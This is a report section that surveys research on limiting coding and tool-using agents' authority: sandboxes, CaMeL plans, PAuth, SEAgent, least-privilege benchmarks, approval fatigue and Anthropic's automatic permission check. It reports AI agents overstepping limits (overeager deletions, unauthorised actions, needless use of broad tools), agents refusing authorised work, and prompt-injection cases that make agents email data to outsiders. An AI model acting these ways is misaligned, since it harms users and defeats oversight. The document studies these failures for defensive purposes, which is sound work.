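These settings come from Anthropic's documentation, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Cursor, and an announcement by Zed, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent. The description of Auto-review comes from a copy of Cursor's documentation on Tech Dev Notes (2026). In all four products, the agent can ask to go beyond the limits. Zed's sandbox has a gap like Claude Code's. It covers the terminal and web-fetching tools but not the editing tool or MCP servers.

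Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans have started with an automatic permission check in place of most prompts (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026), but the sandbox is still off by default. Codex and Zed, by contrast, ship with a sandbox on by default, though their users still get a prompt when a task needs the network.

A sandbox that is turned on in the settings may still fail to run. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, for instance because a required program is missing, commands run without it unless the user or an administrator has set Claude Code to stop instead. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside a Linux environment that the user has to install. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that some agents' sandboxes switch off inside containers without telling the user. Firms can prevent this by making the sandbox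 compulsory, as OpenAI does for its own staff, whose settings don't allow Codex to run with full access.

Whether sandboxes are on by default probably matters more than how inconvenient they still are. In Prasakis's survey, only 38% of the people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox, even though a third of the respondents worked in security. Of those who had never used a sandbox, 60% had never considered it, and about 26% thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. Making sandboxes easier to configure might persuade the smaller group, but the larger group would be protected only if the sandbox was already on.

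## Benchmark experiments on limited authority

Anthropic's and Cursor's figures on sandboxes measure interruptions, not completed tasks. To measure completed tasks, researchers can use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known correct results. They run the same agent with and without a limit on its authority and compare how many tasks it completes. A benchmark can also show whether agents use authority that their tasks don't require. If agents reliably left that authority unused, broad access would be less dangerous and narrow limits less valuable.

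### A plan written before the data arrives

While scopes and sandboxes restrict what an agent can reach, CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) restricts the agent to a plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL divides the work between two language models. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a short program that makes the tool calls. This model never receives the documents, emails or web pages that those calls return. To get something from that material, such as a summary, the program passes the material to a second model that has no access to sensitive tools.

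Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and email a summary to a colleague, but the notes contain a hidden instruction to send them to a stranger. The second model may read the instruction and try to follow it, but it cannot send anything. The instruction also cannot add a step to the program. If the program has branches, such as asking the user for help when the notes are missing, the data can determine which one runs.

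An attacker could still corrupt a permitted step, for example by getting the second model to put a password in the summary. CaMeL therefore tracks where each value came from and checks it against rules before every tool call. One rule might forbid emailing private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

This protection can fail when one agent instructs another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the job applicants. They had hidden an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent pasted the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model added a step that emailed the applicants' details to that address.

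The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into an instruction and a set of values. The receiving agent's planning model reads the instruction but not the values, and the software rejects any instruction that contains text derived from a tool's output. The messaging agent would then receive an instruction to send the provided content to the named recipient, with the summary stored separately.

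### What a fixed plan costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the effect of limiting agents' authority on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks in which a coordinating agent delegates to four specialists. They excluded 29 tasks that no agent could complete as written, which left 112.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
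| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

Separating instructions from values reduced performance by an average of only 3.2 percentage points beyond the loss from ordinary CaMeL. CaMeL itself caused a larger loss, and the combined loss ranged from 8 points for GPT-5.5 to 37.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Stronger models generally lost less, though each figure is uncertain by about 6 to 9 points.

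Losses of this size could change a firm's choice. The earlier cost comparison used an invented value of $20 per task. At that value, GPT-5.5's loss would cost $1.60 per task and bring the total cost of limited authority to $3.15, still less than the $5.00 for broad access if the firm bears every loss. Fable 5's loss of 20.5 points would cost $4.10 and raise the total to $5.65, making broad access cheaper.

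Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before receiving any data. Sometimes a tool's result showed that another step was needed, but the program had no branch for it. In other cases a specialist could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, which the coordinator's program used without detecting the mismatch. The shop's checkout repair would be hard to plan this way, because the agent has to read the code before it can choose which file to edit.

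The planning model also has to know the format of each tool's output in advance. If a search returns a list of names inside a larger record, the program must contain the code to extract it. The benchmark's tool descriptions omitted the output format, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added it for every tool. They consider this a modest job that each developer does once. It could be a larger burden for a firm that uses hundreds of outside tools whose developers haven't done it.

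The security tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office, banking, Slack and travel tasks with prompt injections. The researchers divided its tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each model under each arrangement. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and none with multi-CaMeL.

GPT-5.5, however, resisted every attack without protection, so multi-CaMeL only reduced its completed tasks, from 86.6% to 66.0%. This result probably understates CaMeL's value, since the benchmark's attacks do not adapt to the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attacks succeeded against every leading model tested. They also ran CaMeL without any rules on where data may go, and adding such rules might reduce completed tasks further.

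### Approving a task instead of a tool

An OAuth scope for transfers cannot limit an agent to sending $100 to Bob. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, propose that each service authorize only the calls that the user's task implies. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Citi a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account. Their system, PAuth, would handle it as follows:

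1. Both banks receive the text of the task. Each bank's language model translates it into a short program, and ordinary code works out which calls that bank should expect. Chase expects one transfer to Citi for a quarter of the balance.
2. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $400 with a digital signature that shows which request produced the figure.
3. The agent asks Chase to send $100 and attaches the signed balance. Chase divides 400 by 4 and accepts. If the agent had asked for $101 or named another recipient, Chase would have asked the user.

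Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on their benchmark, AuthBench, which contains 100 tasks, most adapted from AgentDojo, and 634 calls that departed from those tasks. Some of these calls changed an amount or recipient, some used an unrelated tool, and others skipped a condition such as a budget check. PAuth stopped all 634 calls.

The rate of false refusals depended on how the user worded the task. With the original wording, 71 tasks ran without interruption, and PAuth questioned the user on the other 29. One task asked the agent to update the rent payment without giving the new amount. After the researchers added such details to the 29 tasks, all 100 ran without interruption. In practice, the user or the agent would have to add the details, so PAuth moves some of the work from approving calls to writing a precise request.

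That can still save effort, because 44 of the 100 tasks need at least three tool calls and 26 need at least five. At the earlier rate of 25 cents per approval, approving each step of a five-call task would take $1.25 worth of a person's time. PAuth's language-model costs were $0.002 to $0.038 per task for each service, or at most $0.19 for a task involving five services. If 29% of tasks each raised one question, the questions would add about 7 cents per task on average.

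The test was favourable to PAuth. Its designers chose the forbidden calls, rewrote the vague tasks and assumed that users review every task before submitting it. When PAuth blocked a call, it asked the user whether to allow it, so a hijacked agent that made 634 forbidden calls could produce 634 questions, any of which a tired user might approve. Every service also receives the text of the task, so a bank would learn what the user had asked of other companies.

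PAuth's 100% and multi-CaMeL's 66% are not comparable, although both tests used AgentDojo tasks. Sharma and colleagues mainly tested whether services would accept the correct calls, while Peters-Gill and colleagues counted how many tasks a model finished under its own plan.

In a different benchmark also called AuthBench (Yan and colleagues, 2026), models write the permissions a coding task needs before the work starts. According to the summary in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026), leading models left out access the task required and granted access it didn't need. Firms therefore can't yet rely on a model alone to write these permissions.

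### Rules that follow the data

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, which lets an agent change its plan as it works. A person or a model first labels every tool, database and agent, for example by how sensitive its actions are and whether its content comes from an unchecked source. SEAgent then tracks what the agent reads, and one rule blocks sensitive changes once the agent has read unchecked outside material.

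The researchers measured SEAgent's effect on ordinary work with API-Bank, a benchmark of 214 tasks and 52 tools. On tasks with one tool, the agent made 74.7% of calls correctly with SEAgent and 70.3% without it. With two tools, the figures were 71.3% and 79.3%, and with three or more, 67.9% and 63.4%. Accuracy was higher with SEAgent in two of the three groups and lower in the other, so the results don't clearly show that it made the agent less capable. SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks, in which the agent consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Tasks took 9 to 13 seconds on average with SEAgent, about the same as without it.

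IsolateGPT, an older system that runs each tool under a separate language model, did much worse on the same tasks with the same tools. It wrongly blocked 18.3% of two-tool tasks and took 34 seconds on average, compared with about 10 seconds without protection. The comparison is fair because the tasks and tools matched, and it shows that a poorly designed limit can hurt performance far more than a well-designed one.

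Ji and colleagues also report that SEAgent reduced token use by more than 38% in one set of multi-agent tasks. (Tokens are the units of text that models process and developers pay for.) The reduction came from a memory component that shortens the conversation history, and the researchers had switched off rule enforcement for that test, so it is not evidence that limits save tokens. The same component increased token use by about a third on API-Bank's short tasks. Checking the rules took only 3 to 6 milliseconds per task.

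SEAgent stopped every attack on AgentDojo, where 39% succeeded against an unprotected agent. But the researchers measured ordinary work on a different benchmark, API-Bank, so their results do not show how many of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks the agent could still finish. Many useful tasks require an agent to read outside material and then act on it, such as paying an emailed bill, and a rule that stops attacks could also block these tasks.

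### Choosing among tools when one fails

All these systems stop an agent from exceeding its limits. But an agent may have several permitted tools for the same job, some with far more authority than others. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested which ones agents choose. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated scenarios, each with three narrow tools and three broad ones, and any of the six can complete the task. One scenario asks the agent to change an employee's manager. The narrow tools use the personnel department's normal process, while the broad ones write directly to the database or use master credentials to change every company directory.

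The narrow tools at first return temporary errors, such as a lost connection. The agent has five turns and can retry the same tool, try another or stop. Yang and colleagues count a choice as over-privileged if the agent uses a broad tool before trying every narrow one. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, did so in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

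Agents used broad tools mostly after an error. Of GPT-5.2's 53 over-privileged choices, five came before any narrow tool had failed, 13 followed one failure and 35 followed two. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, another team, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), reran the scenarios with and without the errors. Qwen3-8B used a broad tool in 8.1% of scenarios without errors and did so prematurely in 56.6% of scenarios with them.

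The high rates therefore describe agents working with unreliable tools, since Yang and colleagues deliberately made errors common. A firm could avoid many over-privileged choices by making its narrow tools reliable, and avoid the rest by withholding the broad ones. The simulation also simplifies the choice by labeling the tools in each scenario as narrow or broad, whereas some real tasks have no single smallest permission.

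### Showing agents how powerful their tools are

Parkinson and colleagues also tested whether agents choose tools with less authority when told how much each one carries. Enforcement systems usually do not provide this information. Zhu and colleagues' MiniScope (2025), for example, arranges permissions in a hierarchy and limits an agent to what its task needs, but does not indicate which of the agent's remaining tools is the most powerful.

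The researchers gave each tool a label, such as "administer, cost 9/10". They ran eight models through all 544 scenarios with no extra information, with the labels, with an instruction to use the least privilege and retry after errors, and with both. The results for two of the larger models were:

| Model and information given | Used a broad tool before trying every narrow one | Used a broad tool at any point | Finished with narrow tools only |
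|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, none | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2.5, labels | 5.5% | 76.5% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K2.5, instruction | 3.9% | 69.1% | 19.9% |
| Kimi K2.5, both | 1.7% | 57.0% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, none | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The first column of results uses Yang and colleagues' measure, which stops counting once an agent has tried every narrow tool. Kimi scores only 18.0% on this measure, but it eventually used a broad tool in 87.3% of scenarios. These later uses were also unnecessary, because a second attempt with any narrow tool would have succeeded. On most models, the labels mainly made agents try the narrow tools before using a broad one. The instruction was better at preventing the use of broad tools, probably because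 it told agents to retry.

Labels showing a tool's response time, which is unrelated to privilege, did not help any model, so the agents were responding to the information about privilege. The labels don't have to be perfect. In a smaller test of 100 scenarios on two models, most of the benefit remained when the researchers replaced 30% of the cost scores with random numbers. These results are consistent with Xu's finding that models chose narrower permissions when they could see how many operations each one allowed.

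Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a broad tool, but it finished only 19.9% of the scenarios without extra information. It usually tried each narrow tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. The instruction raised its completion rate to 32.0%.

Labelling tools is cheap compared with training a model, and testing the five larger models cost about $118 in total. A language model produced most of the labels, and an independent reviewer agreed with its choice of read, write or administer for 82% of a sample. Even with labels and instruction, five of the eight models finished fewer than a third of the scenarios using only narrow tools, so a firm would still need to withhold tools that could do serious damage.

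### Training models to use less authority

General safety training did not reliably teach models to choose narrow tools. Yang and colleagues tested two small models after training that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. One model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The other model's rate of over-privileged choices fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%.

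The researchers then trained models to prefer narrow tools and tolerate temporary errors. This reduced Qwen3-8B's over-privileged choices to 27.0% of scenarios, and its scores on general knowledge, mathematics and tool selection hardly changed. But the training scenarios followed the same design as the benchmark, so it is unclear whether the improvement would extend to other kinds of work.

Tu and Tu offer a better test of this. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on 1,500 tasks that used a command line and MCP tools. Software scored every action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority: changing data, running programs, reaching outside services, reading secrets, affecting a wide area and making lasting changes. For each kind, the excess was:

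excess = max(highest level the agent used − level the task needed, 0)

The training rewarded finished tasks and penalised excess authority. The researchers then ran the model several times on each of 500 new tasks. The share of runs in which it finished the task without excess authority rose from 64.4% to 98.5%.

Most of that gain came from finishing more tasks. Overall task success rose by about 30 percentage points, while the share of attempts that succeeded but used excess authority fell from 4.6% to 0.8%. That reduction is still valuable because it did not come from completing fewer tasks. The result comes from the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of tasks, the model from that run finished 97.6% of attempts without excess authority, compared with about 86% for the other two.

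On ToolPrivBench, the training barely changed the rate of over-privileged choices under the default instructions, which was 45.2% before and 45.0% after. Tu and Tu then trained the model on 400 more tasks, half of them written in the style of ToolPrivBench, and the rate fell to 38.1%. Adding an explicit least-privilege instruction lowered it to 26.7%. The model had learned to use less authority in familiar settings, but it needed more training or an explicit instruction to do so elsewhere. Tu and Tu recommend using such training in addition to permission checks and sandboxes.

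### Agents that do more than the user asked

An agent can also exceed a request using only the tools it needs. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to tidy a folder. The agent deletes the temporary files, as it should, but also deletes an old settings file that holds the only copy of the company's live passwords. A sandbox that lets the agent change files in that folder would not prevent the second deletion.

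Qu and colleagues built 500 such scenarios, none involving an attacker, and ran about 7,500 trials with six models and four coding agents. They turned off the agents' permission checks to see what the agents would do without them. The same model behaved very differently in different agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an unauthorised action in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, 10.4% in Gemini CLI, 5.4% in Codex and 1.1% in OpenHands, which pauses to ask whether it should continue.

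Despite this caution, OpenHands completed more tasks than Claude Code across the models (74.8% versus 69.9%). However, the researchers left out OpenHands runs that timed out, so they may have missed some failures caused by waiting. The gap suggests that the software around a model can influence how it uses its authority as much as the model itself does.

Telling the agent what the user had authorised also helped. In an early set of 76 scenarios run in Claude Code, removing a paragraph that set out the limits raised the rate of unauthorised actions by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points, depending on the model. In the main set, which varied several other features of the scenarios, the effect for one of these models fell from 17.1 points to 2.6. Written limits are easy to add, but they may help only a little, and nothing forces the agent to follow them.

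These rates are probably somewhat too high. A person who checked 50 of the runs agreed with only about three-quarters of the violations the automated judge reported. But all the disagreements involved one type of scenario, and the judge missed no violations in the sample. Qu and colleagues' rates also don't describe the products as most people use them, with their checks and sandboxes on.

### Refusing authorized work

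A model can also fail by refusing to use authority that the user has given it. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 135 pairs of office scenarios. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to email a client's contact list to someone at the firm. The memo comes from a verified colleague in one scenario and from an unverified outsider in the other, with identical text. The agent passes only if it follows the first memo and ignores the second, so an agent that always obeyed or always refused would score zero.

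The ten models passed an average of 5.8% of pairs when they had no information about the author or the user's permissions. The pass rate rose to 49% when the researchers supplied the author's status and a list of the user's permissions. Models often lack this information in practice. Siu and colleagues examined the code of OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects agents to chat apps and tools, and three related programs. None gave the model a list of what the user was allowed to do.

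If software had blocked every unauthorized call, the pass rate would have risen only to 63%, because models still failed to carry out 37% of authorized requests. When models gave a reason, they most often said the material was sensitive, even though the user had permission to use it. Supplying permission information did not cause these failures, since the failure rate was between 37% and 39% under every arrangement.

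This weakens the case for relying on the model's own judgement, because a cautious model can fail to use permissions that were carefully chosen for it. But SudoBench's correct answers depend on the assumption that a verified colleague may give someone else's agent a task, which some firms would reject. The researchers also ran each scenario only once, in a simulated office, and gave the model at most five turns.

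### Setup, patience and long tasks

In all these experiments, researchers did most of the setup before the measurements began. Peters-Gill and colleagues expanded tool descriptions, Ji and colleagues labelled tools, and Parkinson and colleagues prepared labels for 3,264 tools. Their figures for completed tasks, time and tokens do not include this work. A firm would have to do similar work for its own tools and repeat some of it whenever those tools changed.

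The benchmarks also do not include users who get tired or want to finish their work. PAuth's count of 29 questions does not show whether people would answer them carefully, rephrase their requests or switch to an agent that asks less. Sharma and colleagues assume that users review each task, an assumption that only a study of real users can test.

Neither ToolPrivBench nor SudoBench tests how an agent's needs change over hours of work, because both stop after five turns. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one GitHub project. A common type of GitHub token would give it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can access. A read-only token would be enough for the summary, but not if the next job required changes,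 such as repairing the program.

One proposal is to give an agent a small amount of permanent authority and let it borrow more for a limited time from a budget that refills. Powerful permissions and risky combinations would use more of the budget, and the agent would see how much before choosing a tool. Its proposers have not tested it. A useful experiment would give agents day-long jobs with needs that neither the user nor the agent knew about at the start, and count how often each way of granting authority stopped the work, interrupted the user or left the agent with authority it no longer needed.

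## Approval prompts and automatic checks in a user study and in use

In ordinary use, people who face many permission prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic published data on it in August 2026, when it announced that an automatic permission check would replace most of Claude Code's prompts. The company was defending a product decision, so it had a reason to choose figures that made prompts look bad. But its data record users' actual behavior, while most other evidence is self-reported.

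### What users do with prompts

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for whole tasks.

Most requests are harmless and a careful reader would approve them, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. An automatic check, which cannot get tired, approved 99.1% of the requests it received in a sample of OpenAI's internal use of Codex in March 2026. The rejected plans are also an imperfect comparison, since users often reject a plan just to ask for changes, but they do show that people will intervene when a decision seems worth their attention.

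Prompts are an expensive way to catch mistakes. At the earlier rate of 25 cents per half minute, answering 100 prompts costs $25 and produces three rejections, at about $8.30 each. If a plan took five minutes to read, reviewing it would cost $2.50, but each rejection would cost only about $6.40.

Many users had turned off some or all approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of the rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive, because a Python program can also delete files or send data.

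A developer who is tired of approving the same test script can quickly write a rule that allows all Python programs, even without wanting a more powerful agent. Each prompt interrupts work, while the harm it might prevent is rare, so turning prompts off seems sensible on almost any day. This suggests that people discard limits that slow down every action, and that a product that insisted on such limits would lose customers to one that did not.

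Some of the sessions without prompts may still have been bounded, since a user can run the agent inside a container and let it act freely there. Anthropic does not report how many users did this.

Surveys of developers support this. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

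Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action this way. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did. Reviewing the code is no substitute for reviewing the actions, because a command that deletes a database or reads a password may leave no trace in the code. Knowing about the danger did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not.

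When Wu and colleagues asked the same developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that were bounded, observable or reversible. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 81% of respondents were more likely to grant access when its scope was clearly bounded.

A better prompt could let users limit the permission they grant. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that 13 of 16 users in a study clicked "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts. The usual button gives the agent unrestricted use of a tool. The study tested a version that gives permission only within a stated boundary, and participants used "Always Allow" more often than before. This version let them avoid future prompts without giving the agent access to everything the tool could reach.

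### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic tested whether people still notice a dangerous request by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer.

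The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The check blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers blocked six that the check had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than the check alone.

People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check's rate stayed level. Fatigue during the session may explain the decline, but it cannot explain why five out of six testers approved the command near the start. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from other work, or they may not have understood the command.

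The testers may also not have cared, since they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, and a mistake would not have harmed them. Someone whose own files were at risk might read more carefully. But the testers knew that somebody was judging their work, which could have made them more attentive than usual. The experiment also used only clearly dangerous commands, so it does not show how either the testers or the check would handle borderline ones.

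People performed much better in an experiment on everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people who did not work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

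The two results are not directly comparable, since an unwanted lounge pass is a different kind of mistake from a destructive command. Yan's participants also saw only 18 requests, all in plain language, whereas developers may see hundreds of technical commands. A command that starts a setup script looks routine even if the script could do anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, users had let actions run without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision. Prompts may therefore work reasonably well when they are few and readable, which would make them better suited to rare, important decisions than to routine commands.

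### How the automatic check works

Anthropic's check sorts the agent's actions into three tiers:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as searching files, run immediately. So do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule.
2. Edits to files in the project folder also run immediately, because the developer can review them later and restore an earlier version.
3. Other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a separate model. It compares each action with the user's request and with a list of prohibited actions, such as destroying data or weakening security.

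The automatic check ignores standing rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. A developer with a rule allowing all Python programs therefore gives the agent less freedom by switching to the check, even though the approval prompts disappear.

The model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something it should block. It works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons about it more slowly and makes the final decision. In March 2026, Anthropic reported these error rates:

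| Stage | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter followed by slower review | 0.4% | 17% |

The figures for ordinary actions come from 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff. At a rate of 0.4%, the check would wrongly block a call about once in every two or three of the shop's hundred-call repairs. This might not interrupt the developer, because the agent receives the reason and can try another approach. Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

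The figures for overeager actions come from only 52 real cases in which the agent tried to do more than its user wanted, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user may ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change without agreeing to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

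Anthropic said the check was a substantial improvement for people who had switched off prompts, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. Few people seem to review that carefully, judging by the testers' 13.6%.

### From an option to the default

Anthropic released the check as a preview on 24 March 2026 and made it available to all Claude Code users on 10 July, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers on these plans for the extra model use. Users who had already chosen another setting kept it, though some received a one-time invitation to switch.

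In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps on the same plans. By November, the check was also the default for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code on every plan, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law are an exception, and administrators at other organisations can turn the check off.

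For a new user, the automatic check now takes less effort than answering prompts or switching them off, so a safer arrangement could become the usual one, although these sessions still start without a sandbox. Being the default is not enough to keep a limit in place, since prompts were also the default and a quarter of sessions began without them. The check is more likely to last because users rarely have a reason to remove it.

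### Do users of the check get more done?

Anthropic says that users of the check on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for others to review and accept.

This figure is observational because users chose whether to turn on the check. Those who did may already have been more productive or had more work suited to long unattended sessions. Pull requests also vary in size and value, so an agent that splits its work into smaller pieces could raise the count without achieving more. Anthropic does not report how many pull requests the same people shipped before they adopted the check, or adjust for differences between the groups. The figure is consistent with a real gain, but it is weak evidence of the gain's size.

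Even an exact measure of the gain over manual approval would answer only part of the question about competition, because a firm's rival may have switched off prompts altogether. The most useful comparison is between agents with the check and agents with neither prompts nor a check. Anthropic does not publish that comparison, but the low rate of wrongful blocks suggests that the difference would be small for ordinary coding.

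Anthropic also had a model grade the harm agents did in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used only sessions from accounts that had agreed to such analysis. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check.

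These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on how often each group was flagged. Suppose each group had 1,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 with manual approval and 260 with the automatic check. If six sessions in each group were harmful, the percentages would be close to those reported, even though the two arrangements were equally safe. The users and their tasks may also have differed. If people used the check for longer and riskier work, the comparison would understate its benefit.

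Anthropic would have had better evidence if it had changed the default for a random half of its customers first, because it could then have compared output and harm between the two halves without relying on people's own choices.

### Telling the check what is allowed

The check's error rates depend heavily on how clearly the user has said what the agent may do. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the March version on 128 tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions. Among the actions the model reviewed, it missed 70.3% of those that exceeded what the user had authorized and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the rest. Both rates are far above Anthropic's own figures, which mostly reflect ordinary work.

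In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (November 2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues used the same tasks to find out why such checks fail. They ran three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and recorded 143 actions outside the permitted scope. In 132 of these cases, the agent broke a rule that the check could not apply because it appeared in neither the user's request nor the tools' output. For instance, one user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying that it should leave other people's files alone.

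The researchers then added one statement of scope to each request. In the example, it permitted the agent to delete only files in the development environment that belonged to a named user and a named part of the software. They submitted the recorded actions to each product's check again:

| Agent | Out-of-scope actions missed, before | After | Permitted actions wrongly blocked, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
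| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The range for Codex covers two runs, and its fall in wrongful blocks could be due to chance. Otherwise, the statements reduced both kinds of error, whereas making a check stricter usually reduces one and increases the other.

Using a stronger model did not have this effect. Codex and Qwen Code missed at least as many out-of-scope actions with the stronger model. Claude Code missed far fewer, but only because the stronger model refused to complete the reviews and the software treats a refusal as a block. Wrongful blocks in a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

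Showing the check what earlier tool calls had returned helped only when the scope was explicit. In a common test across several models, this information left the overall miss rate at around 60% under the original requests, but reduced it from 9% to 2% when a statement of scope was added. For example, the check can use the fact that a file belongs to a colleague only if it also has a rule about colleagues' files.

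The statements also changed what the agents did. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks with each agent, none of the three proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks with the correct final result rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. Here the limits improved the agents' work because they also contained information about what the user wanted. By contrast, CaMeL's fixed plans, which gave the agent no new information, reduced the number of tasks it completed.

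These are the most favourable conditions for stating scope. The tasks were ambiguous by design, and the researchers derived the statements from the answer key, so each one was complete and correct. A real user might forget a rule or not know it. The study did not measure how long people would take to write the statements. If a sentence took half a minute, it would cost 25 cents at the earlier rate, which is little compared with a $20 task that would otherwise go wrong.

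Yan's experiment suggests that users might not decide in advance what an agent may do, even when the software asks them to. One group of 35 participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent later asked, they approved two-thirds of its unrequested actions, compared with 40% among participants who had to approve everything. As a result, the group with rules blocked only about 40% of these actions, compared with 59.6% for the participants without rules. The rules also did not reliably save time when setup was included.

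Deciding in advance whether an agent should ever spend money is hard. Listing the files it may delete today is probably easier, because the user already has a particular job in mind. Software could draft that list from the user's request and ask the user to correct it, much as Claude Code already presents a plan. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people would read the draft.

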